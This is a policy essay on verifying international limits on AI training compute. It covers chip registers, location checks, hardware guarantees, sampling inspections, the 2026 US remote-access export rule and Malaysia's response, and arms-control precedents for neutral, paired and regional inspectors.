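| Confirmation of a computation | That chips did the work their operator declared | Access to logs, and sometimes to code | Mostly research |
| Devices built into chips | That a chip kept to agreed rules | Imports of new chips, or changes to old ones | Research |
| Outside intelligence | That an undeclared site or shipment probably exists | Nothing, though informants need legal protection | National agencies already do this |

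### From counting chips to checking their work

Because few companies make advanced AI chips, a register could record each chip when it leaves the factory. Later owners would then report sales, moves and disposals. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, partly because a developer can link several modest sites to train one model. Keeping a register is mostly paperwork for the host state, but it would give foreigners access to a list of some of the most valuable machines in the country.

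A location check works by timing. A server sends a signal, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must have come from within 750 kilometres. A server in Singapore could show that a chip was not in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away, but not whether it was in Singapore, across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor, or on the Indonesian island of Batam. The check is therefore more useful for finding out whether a chip has gone to China, which matters for export controls, than for confirming that it is in the data centre listed in the register, which matters for safety.

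During a site inspection, inspectors count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could start doing this immediately. The host state would have to issue visas to foreign inspectors and give them a right to enter private property, which in many countries would require a new law.

Inspectors could start checking how a data centre uses its chips by accounting for its chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. The operator would declare how it used them, and inspectors would confirm as much of the declaration as they could, then calculate whether the unconfirmed hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

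One way to confirm a declaration is to repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust to keep secrets, though nobody has built one yet. Inspectors might also infer the type of work from outward signs such as power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart considered this difficult. They thought it more promising to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the building. The slow link would be enough to answer users' questions in text, but not to take part in a large training run. To check these limits, inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to anyone's code.

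With a hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor beside the AI chip would do some of this work. It would record the chip's activity or control its connections to other chips. The processor would sit inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. It could then confirm that the chip had followed a rule without revealing the tenant's model or data. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

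Getting several governments to trust such a device would probably take longer. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study for the British research funding agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect improvised early versions to become unacceptable for international use as worries about attacks grow. For rivals who can't agree on one design, they suggest two security processors in series, one from each bloc, which lock the device if their outputs differ. A country outside both blocs could trust this arrangement as long as it trusted the blocs not to collude. A hedging state can assume that fairly comfortably today, though less so if Washington and Beijing made a private deal.

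The same processor could also enforce rules by blocking any computation that broke them. A decision made elsewhere could then stop machines on the host state's territory. Malaysia would have good reason to accept devices that only report long before accepting any that can switch off its data centres.

Outside intelligence includes satellite images, trade records and informants. Aarne and Petrie expect national agencies to look for violations and pass what they find to the international body, as they do with nuclear weapons. Most of this doesn't require the host state's consent, and the host can do little to prevent it.

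### Checking 300 chips

An inspector does not have to find every chip. Suppose that the register lists 170,000 chips at one site, the number planned for the campus on Batam, and that 1 percent of them are missing. The inspector picks 300 entries at random and looks for those chips. Each has a 99 percent chance of being there, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 percent. The chance of finding at least one gap is the remainder:

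P(at least one gap) = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The chance of finding a gap depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the site. At a site with only 1,000 chips, 10 of them missing, a check of 300 would find a gap about 97 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent were missing at a large site, the same check would find a gap just 26 percent of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 3,000 chips to raise that to 95 percent. The parties therefore have to decide how many missing chips they care about before they can decide how long a visit lasts. On Batam, 1 percent would be 1,700 chips, which is a lot of computing power to risk overlooking.

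For this check, the inspector must know the total number of registered chips and be sure that nobody has changed the register since the draw. Neither the operator nor the inspector should control the draw, so each can contribute a random number to it. The inspector then has to see the 300 chips, or at least their serial numbers, in the locations listed in the register.

The operator can keep nearly everything else secret. The inspector does not need to know who rents the chips, what they pay or what they are computing, or to see their data, code or model weights. Even the other 169,700 entries can stay secret. Before the draw, the operator would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the entry. After the draw, it would reveal only the 300 selected entries.

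A gap between the register and the chips on site can have an innocent cause, such as a technician replacing a failed chip and forgetting to update the register. An honest operator with errors in 1 percent of its entries would fail this check as often as one that had sold 1 percent of its chips. To avoid treating poor record-keeping as cheating, the agreement would have to give operators time to explain a gap before the body reported it as a violation.

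Passing the check shows only that the listed chips are present. To learn whether the list is complete, inspectors would compare it with the chip makers' shipping records and count the machines in the building. Aarne and Petrie apply the same sampling formula to factories. If testers examined one finished security device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000.

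### The American rule of November 2026

US export controls already affect data centres in host states. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls for the Commerce Department, released a rule on renting advanced chips from abroad. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The US already restricted shipments of these chips to China, and the rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round those restrictions by using such chips remotely in a third country.

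The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two licence requirements. One depends on the data centre's tenants. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

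Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with its arithmetic precision. About 760 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips would reach it. Sites that operate as a single data centre count as one. A data centre that later takes on a Chinese tenant also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Centres already serving such tenants have 90 days from 19 November, when the rule took effect, to get one.

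The other requirement depends on the country. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. An exporter may therefore need a licence to supply a Malaysian company in Johor but not its American neighbour.

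The rule also puts pressure on governments. The Commerce Department says it will watch for "countries that tolerate evasion" and lists possible consequences, including import restrictions and further licence requirements. Some of this may change, because the department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers the department's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals open to challenge. The focus on the customer's nationality predates the rule. In guidance from May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters they needed licences for chips meant for companies with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips were going.

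### One inspection, two sets of rules

Suppose a Malaysian company rents 3,000 H100 chips in Johor to a Chinese developer, and an international safety agreement forbids any training run of more than 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips would perform about 3.7 × 10^25 operations in a year, so even two years of continuous work would not reach the limit. A safety inspector counts the chips, confirms that they are not linked to chips elsewhere, and reports no violation.

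The same 3,000 chips come to about 47 million units of processing performance, nearly four times the American threshold. If the Malaysian company has no licence, the inspector's count becomes evidence of an export offence. The company could lose its supply of chips, and the American government might ask why the Malaysian government had tolerated the offence.

The American government justifies its rule partly by warning that advanced models could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and an AI safety body would worry about these risks too. But the rule depends mostly on the customer's nationality, while the imagined agreement depends on the amount of computing. An American company could use ten times as many chips as a Chinese tenant in the next building without falling under the rule's limit on Chinese tenants, even though a safety inspector would have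 far more reason to visit the American company.

The confusion could also hurt American companies. An inspector's record of which of them rented space in Johor, and how much, would be of great commercial interest to Beijing. And since Malaysia buys chips from Huawei as well as Nvidia, Washington could learn from a full register how many of Huawei's chips had gone abroad. The Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could itself breach American export rules.

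### Chip tracking in Congress

American law may soon require checks on exported chips that look even more like safety inspections. The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department ensure that advanced chips sold abroad have a means of showing whether they have been diverted. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. One permitted method is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the place where the buyer is approved to keep the chips. Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean random or at short notice, as a serious inspection would have to be.

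The department could instead choose statements from the companies or signals that check a chip's location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so this is decent evidence that location checks are feasible, but not proof that they work.

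In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan, which gave the sponsors the last approval they needed to add the measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The measures were not law as of 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

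If the tracking requirement passes, auditors acting under American law could be checking chip serial numbers in Johor's data centres before any AI safety body exists. An international inspector who arrived later would check the same numbers, and the operator would suspect the inspector and the auditors of sharing information.

### Malaysia's answer

*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and that the new rule may endanger projects that rely on Chinese demand. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) recounts an earlier New York Times report of one such arrangement, in which a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese firm Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian group.

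The government's first responses were cooperative. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that on 12 November, a few days before the American rule appeared, the trade minister said Malaysia was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. On 18 November he said operators should comply with the American rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government would notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially informed it of the requirements. The government was also investigating claims that companies had re-exported chips.

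In an interview with the South China Morning Post, summarised in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026), the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, then explained how far this cooperation went. He accepted that Washington could forbid an American company to export to China, and said Malaysia would observe that condition "because that is the agreement you have with your company". But Malaysia would keep working with Chinese investors and companies, and would monitor Chinese firms' compliance with Beijing's rules in the same way. He denied tilting towards China, though he said he generally found it easier to deal with. He also said that foreign investors who wanted the government's help in protecting their supply chains would have to pay for it.

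Anwar's reading of the rule is quite a skilful hedge. He treats the American restriction as a condition of sale that Malaysia respects, not as a policy it shares. Beijing can accept that position, and Anwar said it had raised no concerns.

But the rule goes further than Anwar acknowledges. It covers Malaysian operators as well as American ones, and the new country licence applies mainly to non-American companies. The Commerce Department also intends to judge Malaysia by what it tolerates, so the government can't stand aside while Washington deals with its own companies. Anwar's distinction will be hard to maintain if the department asks Malaysia for a list of Chinese tenants.

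Malaysia's proposed monitoring law could make that request more likely, since the government would then have a list for Washington to demand. The law would also help an AI safety body, which could audit Malaysia's records, much as the IAEA audits states' nuclear accounts, instead of compiling its own. The body's rules would determine whether Malaysia could share its records with the body without appearing to share them with Washington.

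### Separating safety from export enforcement

A hedging host state would need three promises in the agreement:

1. The body uses its findings only to decide whether members are keeping the agreement.
2. The same limits and checks apply to every owner and tenant, and to every make of chip.
3. The body gives no inspection data to national authorities that enforce export controls or sanctions.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for limiting the use of findings. Members that receive confidential information from the inspectorate may use it "exclusively" in connection with their rights and duties under the convention. Chemical companies also had trade secrets to protect, and most governments joined anyway. An AI agreement could use similar wording and add that no member may rely on an inspection report to prosecute a company or refuse a licence.

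Equal rules would exclude anything like the American exemption for American-owned companies. They would also affect the choice of verification method. If Congress required location devices in exported American chips, Huawei's chips in the same building might have nothing comparable. A body that relied on those devices would monitor Nvidia's customers closely and Huawei's hardly at all. Inspectors would have to check all the chips in person until both makers offered equivalent devices that both governments trusted. The limits should be based on computing performance, so that they apply equally to every maker's chips.

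The ban on passing data to enforcement agencies matters most, because a breach could end the inspections. The UN commission that disarmed Iraq after the 1991 war had staff on loan from governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work as cover for eavesdropping on Iraqi communications. Iraq had obstructed the commission for years and had reasons to discredit it, but the reports made the accusation of spying hard to dismiss. That December, the Security Council replaced the commission with one whose inspectors were UN employees. An AI body would need separate rules on who employs its inspectors and what data they may pass on.

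Data is easiest to protect when inspectors never collect it. In the Johor example, the inspector did not need the tenant's name. An agreement that limited a developer's total computing across several sites would need some way to link the developer's use of each site, but the body could give each tenant a code number and keep the matching names sealed. The body should also withhold the names from the Malaysian government, which could then truthfully tell Washington that it had learned nothing from the inspectors about who rented what.

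Members would still need to know the results. If technical staff reported automatically to every member, the American and Chinese governments would receive the report too, so it should be limited to whether a site passed, failed or still had something to explain. National intelligence agencies could give the body information but would not receive inspection data in return.

This separation would only keep the safety body from becoming another source of data for Washington, which can still demand records from American companies, attach conditions to licences and, if the bill passes, send its own auditors. But it would help Malaysia defend the inspections to Beijing as having no part in American enforcement.

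### Would the limits hide violations?

American officials would object that safety inspectors who found smuggled Nvidia chips could not, under these rules, tell the Commerce Department. An organisation that the United States helped to pay for would then be protecting people who had broken American law. The chips might also be dangerous, since smuggled chips are the least likely to be on any register. And a host state could hide something by calling it confidential.

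Requiring chips to be registered would address much of this complaint. Unregistered chips would break the agreement however they got into the building. Inspectors would report the number of unregistered chips and their location to every member, but not who sold them or who was renting them. The host would then have to register the chips or explain them. An American investigator could still take an interest in the site after reading the report, and no rule could prevent that, but the investigator would have to build the case from other evidence.

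Secrecy also makes registration more likely. An operator with smuggled chips has no reason to list them if prosecutors will see the list, and a government that fears American penalties has little reason to make the operator register. Without limits on who sees the list, inspectors might never get into the building.

The limits should not protect a violation of the agreement. If a tenant exceeded the training limit and did not stop, other members would need to know who it was and what it had done. The agreement could set a deadline, perhaps 30 days after the first report, after which the body would unseal the tenant's name and the relevant records for all members at once. Host states would have to accept this when they joined, because a host that could refuse later could shield a favoured tenant.

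Some export offences would still go unpunished even when inspectors had seen the evidence, and Washington may decide that this is unacceptable. Its control over the supply of American chips already gives it considerable power over host states, so it does not need a safety body to find out about Johor. But it can't use export controls to learn how Huawei's chips are being used in Malaysia, or to get an inspector into a data centre in China. If the United States wants those things, it will have to offer Beijing the same assurance that Malaysia needs, because China would not admit inspectors who reported to the Commerce Department.

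## Who may inspect: neutral, paired and regional verifiers

Rules about what inspectors may report do little good if nobody trusts the inspectors. Beijing would expect an American inspector to talk to American officials whatever the agreement said, and Washington would expect the same of a Chinese one. In arms control, governments have tried three approaches to this problem: neutral inspectors from states in neither camp, paired inspectors with each side naming an equal number, and regional arrangements in which neighbours inspect one another.

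### Eight states and a test ban

The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee began meeting in Geneva in March 1962, with five seats for Western states, five for the Soviet bloc, and eight for Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. A British member of parliament called this last group the "eight neutral members", according to Hansard (1962), but Brazil and Mexico had a defence treaty with the United States. Both counted as non-aligned because they were in neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact.

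The United States and Britain wanted a nuclear test ban to include visits to the sites of suspicious tremors, because instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying. On 16 April 1962, the eight non-aligned members of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee submitted a joint memorandum that they described as a set of new ideas, not a complete plan, according to the committee's records. Under their proposal, national observation posts would send data to an international commission of "highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries". Each party would have to give the commission the facts about any suspicious event, and "could invite" it to visit the site.

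The Soviet Union and the United States read "could invite" differently. A Soviet delegate told the committee that the phrase ruled out compulsory inspection. The American delegation, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, rejected this "invitational inspection" reading as incorrect. But it also advised Washington to relate any new American move "at least superficially" to the eight nations' proposals, and worried about what to do if the Soviet Union drafted a treaty based on them. So the eight had some influence, since neither nuclear power wanted to be seen rejecting their text.

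They had much less influence over the outcome. In September 1962, according to the United Nations, one delegation suggested that the scientific commission start interim work before there was a treaty. Governments never set the commission up. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections a year and Moscow was offering three. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests everywhere except underground, which avoided the need for inspectors. Both sides had been able to accept the memorandum because its vague wording left open the one question that divided them.

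### How seismologists built a network

Sweden later found a more productive role by working on the instruments. *The GSE Story*, by Console, recounts that Sweden submitted a paper in March 1976 on international cooperation in monitoring a test ban. It then formally proposed a group of experts to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1976), the successor to the eighteen-nation body, which set it up that July. A Swede, Ola Dahlman, chaired the group in 1991 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). But *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, notes that the group's scientific secretary came from Norway, a NATO member, for all twenty years of its existence. American and Soviet scientists also took part, so the group was never purely neutral.

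The experts worked out which stations a network would need and how to exchange and analyse their recordings, and they tested their ideas in worldwide trials before any treaty existed. The third trial, described in *GSETT 3* (1994), was meant to be realistic enough to show whether such a network could operate day to day. Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies then planned for a test ban, and gave the group much of the credit. As the group's secretary, Ringdal was not a neutral judge, but the treaty's negotiators did build on the group's work.

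The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for more than 300 monitoring stations, most of which now operate. The United States and China both host some, although neither has ratified the treaty and it is not in force. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Its data centre in Vienna sends recordings and analysis to the member states, but under the treaty each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The eight states of 1962 had proposed both monitoring and an international commission of neutral scientists to help settle that question, but only the monitoring now exists.

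AI verifiers could copy the seismologists' trials more easily than their network. Seismic waves cross borders, so a scientist in Norway could study a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission. A training run sends no comparable signal abroad, so verifiers have to enter the building or trust a device inside it. The seismologists also had twenty years between their first meeting and the treaty, and an AI agreement would be needed far sooner.

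### Equal numbers from each side

The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons, and a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check that they complied. Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission* explains that the commission's members were neutral only in the sense that their forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both members of the Soviet bloc.

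*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson 2006) describes how little the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission could see in Korea. The commission had teams at five ports of entry in each half of the country, and mobile teams to investigate complaints elsewhere. In the North, inspectors had to announce a check two hours ahead and could not examine original documents. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, inspected the railway stations at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, and found boxes of apples and some scrap metal. He thought effective control would take at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

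In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a mobile team to investigate a report that North Korea had smuggled jet fighters into the country in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members refused, then delayed. When the team reached the airfield, it found no containers. The Swiss member asked for the flight log, to see whether the fighters at the base had arrived before or after the armistice, and the base commander refused. The Czechoslovaks then proposed reporting that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not agree, so the commission made no report.

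Jonsson finds that from April 1954 South Korea imposed restrictions on inspectors much like the North's, and that the UN Command had been careless with its own reports. Time magazine was only partly right when it reported, at the end of the inspections, that inspectors had "freely ranged South Korea" while the communists obstructed them in the North. The North was probably worse, although Jonsson relies mostly on Swedish, Swiss and South Korean sources, which represent the Polish and Czechoslovak side less fully.

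The United States came to believe the commission limited American rearmament but not North Korea's, and pressed Sweden and Switzerland to leave. Both thought the commission was ineffective, but they refused to withdraw on American terms because doing so would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending the inspections in the South, and all the teams withdrew within two weeks. A year later the Command also renounced the ban on new weapons.

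The voting explains much of this failure. North Korea and China had chosen two of the four members and the other side had chosen the other two, so a finding against either side needed the vote of a state that side had chosen. Later commissions tried other arrangements.

| Commission | Members | How it decided |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, supervision, 1953 | Sweden, Switzerland, Poland, Czechoslovakia | Two against two, with no referee |
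| Korea, prisoners of war, 1953 | The same four, with India in the chair | Majority |
| Vietnam, 1954 | Canada, Poland, with India in the chair | Majority, but unanimity on the gravest violations |
| Vietnam, 1973 | Canada, Indonesia, Hungary, Poland | Unanimity |

The commission on prisoners dealt with soldiers who did not want to go home. A deadline mattered more than India's tie-breaking vote. Under the armistice, prisoners who still refused to return had to regain civilian status within 120 days, a limit that the United Nations recorded was meant to stop either side from delaying their release. The commission's members quarrelled to the end. In January 1954 India handed the remaining prisoners back to the sides that had captured them, and the UN Command freed more than 20,000 when the deadline passed.

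The Geneva agreements of 1954 set up similar commissions for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, each made up of Canada, Poland and India, which served as chairman. In Vietnam, India could break ties between Canada and Poland, so the commission reached findings that one with two members on each side could not have. In June 1962 India and Canada reported, over Poland's dissent, that North Vietnam was sending men and arms into the South and that South Vietnam was receiving forbidden American military aid. In February 1965 India joined Poland, over Canada's dissent, in a report on American and South Vietnamese air strikes against the North. Neither report stopped the fighting, because the commission could not make anyone comply and its teams depended on the local authorities for access and transport.

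Adding one neutral member prevents tied votes but puts all the pressure on that member. Every finding in Vietnam showed which side India had joined, a position hedging states would try hard to avoid. The 1973 commission had no tie-breaking member and needed unanimity, so it too deadlocked, and Canada left within months.

The rules for handling disagreements between inspectors matter as much as who the inspectors are. In Korea, a disagreement prevented any report, which helped whoever was breaking the rules. The proposal for AI chips with two security processors, one from each bloc, would have the opposite effect, because a disagreement would lock the hardware. An AI agreement could also require each human inspector to sign their own chip count and send it to all the parties, so that no one could suppress a count by refusing to sign the joint report.

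### Neighbours who inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s Brazil and Argentina both had nuclear activities outside international inspection, and each suspected the other's intentions. Neither would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory. An archival history, *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), traces the proposals for checking these programmes. Paul Findley, an American congressman, suggested mutual inspections in 1977. Argentina was interested, but Brazil dismissed it. Relations improved after the two countries settled a dispute over river dams in 1979 and Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain. Military rule ended in both countries soon afterwards, and their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants.

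Brazil and Argentina originally planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's facilities. Officials abandoned the plan when they realised that any discrepancy could turn directly into a dispute between the two governments. In July 1991 they instead created a separate organisation, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). A Brazilian naval officer compared the agency to cotton placed between two crystals.

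ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) explains that most inspectors work for the agency only during missions and otherwise have regular jobs in the nuclear sector, so they know the technology well. The two governments split a budget of about $5 million a year equally. In 2025 ABACC had 98 inspectors, safeguarded 75 facilities and carried out 119 inspections. Marzo (2025) counts more than 3,500 inspections since the agency began, over 350 of them unannounced.

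Two neighbours could also cheat together, and some American and European observers feared at first that Brazil and Argentina might build a joint bomb. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA therefore signed a four-party agreement in December 1991 under which the IAEA also inspects. It took effect in March 1994. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, the two agencies coordinate their visits but draw independent conclusions. ABACC took about three years to convince the IAEA that it could do serious technical work.

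ABACC has a much better record than the Korean commission, but it had an easier job. Brazil and Argentina had already decided to give up nuclear explosives, and ABACC has never had to report that either was cheating. Two of its senior officials told Dunlap that ABACC had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence between the neighbours, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. They disagreed about whether other regions could copy it. One thought parts of the system might work even in the Middle East, while the other stressed that trust had begun between the two countries' engineers and then spread to politicians.

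The obvious candidates for mutual AI inspections are Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, whose data centres in Johor, Singapore and Batam are close together. Each country would reveal about as much as it learned. They also compete for the same investment, so their inspectors would have a reason to look carefully at a neighbour's site. But all three earn money from data centres and might prefer not to ask awkward questions, so they would also need an outside inspectorate like the IAEA.

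Dunlap doubts that the ABACC model would work where only one rival has nuclear weapons. The United States and China are much closer to equals in AI, which makes them more like Brazil and Argentina. Each has advanced developers and enough specialists to inspect the other. But they lack the decade of improving relations that preceded ABACC.

### The right to refuse an inspector

Each international inspector already needs the consent of the state they visit. Under IAEA rules, the agency's head proposes an inspector to a country, which has 30 days to accept or refuse. The country can also object at any time to an inspector it has already accepted. The agency must then propose someone else, and it can take repeated refusals to its Board.

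This rule makes inspection easier for a hedging state to accept. Malaysia, for example, could turn down a former American export-control official without rejecting inspection or publicly accusing anyone of spying. But a state with something to hide can use the same right to remove the inspectors most likely to find it. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, and the IAEA said it had now lost about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran, including enrichment specialists. The agency called the step "formally permitted" but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented. Its Board took no action when it met that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

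An AI agreement could keep states' right to reject inspectors but limit the damage. Once a year, each state might strike a fixed share of names, say one in five, from a common list, and the body would then draw teams at random from the rest. Another useful limit comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state cannot remove anyone from the team once it has been notified of an inspection. These limits would matter more for AI than for most fields because very few people know how to examine chips and training records, and removing five of them could cripple an inspection.

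### Should middle powers inspect AI?

The argument for middle powers as verifiers has four premises:

1. A middle power that depends on both the United States and China loses if it favours either.
2. Both of them know this, so both can believe its reports.
3. It has the technical skill to inspect.
4. It can resist pressure to change its findings.

A middle power that depends on both sides has a reason to avoid offending either, but this doesn't give it a reason to be accurate, because it also loses by telling the truth about a violation. If Indonesian inspectors found 20,000 undeclared chips in China, an honest report would anger Beijing just as much as a biased one. The safest finding for Indonesia would be that the evidence is inconclusive, whatever the evidence is. India has abstained on Iran at the IAEA since 2022 for similar reasons, but a verifier has to reach a finding to be useful.

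There is also little sign that Washington and Beijing would see the same states as impartial. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) selected its sample partly by scoring economic weight, computing infrastructure, diplomacy and other factors. Fourteen of the twenty belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Sixteen are Friends of the Hiroshima AI Process, which began in the G7. China is in neither group. The sample includes Taiwan, and the score rewards democracy, so a different method would have produced a less Western list. Still, an official in Beijing would see mostly Washington's friends on it, and an American official might see mostly Beijing's friends on a list of WAICO members.

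However, the powers only have to accept a state for a particular job, as both sides accepted India in Korea and Vietnam. They do not have to agree that it is neutral. Each could strike countries from a list, just as a state can refuse individual inspectors. The risk is that their combined objections would rule out nearly every country with the necessary skill.

The AI institutes' joint tests show that some middle powers can test how a model behaves, but examining a chip for tampering or confirming what a data centre has computed is different work. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have more of the relevant engineers than most middle powers, and all four are American allies. Lack of skill is still the easiest objection to overcome, because governments can train people. ABACC manages with fewer than a hundred inspectors, most of them part-time, though its two member countries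 already had decades of nuclear experience.

The hardest objection is that a middle power may be vulnerable to pressure. The argument holds only if it depends on both sides enough to stay fair, but not so much that either can dictate its findings, and these conditions are in tension. Sweden and Switzerland resisted Washington over Korea by refusing to leave, but they could not save the inspections. A state whose data centres run on American chips and whose largest export market is China would have more to lose than either of them did. Washington's draft letter about WAICO and its chip rule of November 2026 show how it might apply pressure.

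Keeping governments out of the findings can relieve some of this pressure on them. If the international body employed the inspectors on long contracts, mixed their nationalities and chose each team by lot, Indonesia's government could truthfully say that it had no part in a report on China. Beijing might still blame it, but less than if Indonesia had to vote for the report or sign it. The case for recruiting inspectors from many middle powers is therefore stronger than the case for making one middle power the referee.

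### The theory of technological swing states

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, makes the fullest academic case for middle powers as intermediaries. Tran calls them "technological swing states", which have considerable technical and political capacity and some freedom to choose their alignment, but can't impose rules on others. In Tran's account, regulators rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures because even developers cannot fully explain what a large model does, and companies and governments have reasons to keep secrets. This gives influence to whoever runs those checks. When the great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, Tran argues, a technically capable state that deals with both can use its credibility to certify and mediate.

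Tran uses ideas from network theory to describe each state's position but does not measure the networks or test a formal model. The evidence comes from three case studies that use process tracing, which follows a sequence of decisions to see how one led to another.

South Korea's tactic was delay. When the American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 threatened factories that Samsung and SK Hynix operate in China, South Korea obtained exemptions that let them keep importing American equipment. Singapore aligned selectively, working with different powers on different tasks. Its 2019 Model AI Governance Framework became a template for some industry groups, which Tran credits to Singapore's reliable institutions and its position as a data hub. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift the discussion's focus from security and precaution towards development and inclusion.

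These cases show that middle powers can win exemptions and influence guidelines, but not that the United States or China would let one of them check its compliance with a limit. Washington granted the exemptions to South Korea, an ally, and could withdraw them. In August 2025 it announced that it would end them in their existing form. Tran acknowledges that they were fragile, but also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the American diffusion framework as partial protection, although that framework no longer existed. Singapore's guidance was voluntary for companies, and India succeeded in shaping the wording of statements that nobody had to verify.

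All three cases are also meant to illustrate influence, so we can't use them to estimate how often states in similar positions tried to mediate and failed. Tran acknowledges that the study is an initial exploration, not a full causal theory, and that it leaves out Brazil, Canada, Indonesia and the UAE.

The argument from opacity fits some kinds of verification better than others. Inspectors do not need to understand a model's reasoning to count the chips that trained it, but they do need access to the data centre, and good procedures in Singapore will not get them into one in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. Opacity matters more for tests of whether a model is dangerous, where results depend heavily on method and the tester's reputation matters a good deal.

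### What these states have done so far

The few practical examples from 2025 and 2026 include the joint tests, the New Delhi declaration, and a conference that Singapore hosted in April 2025, where researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutions helped set shared priorities for AI safety research.

This is hosting and technical cooperation, roughly the stage Sweden had reached in 1976. No middle power is publicly known to have inspected an American or Chinese AI developer on behalf of the other government, and the two governments do not yet have an agreement that sets limits for an inspector to check.

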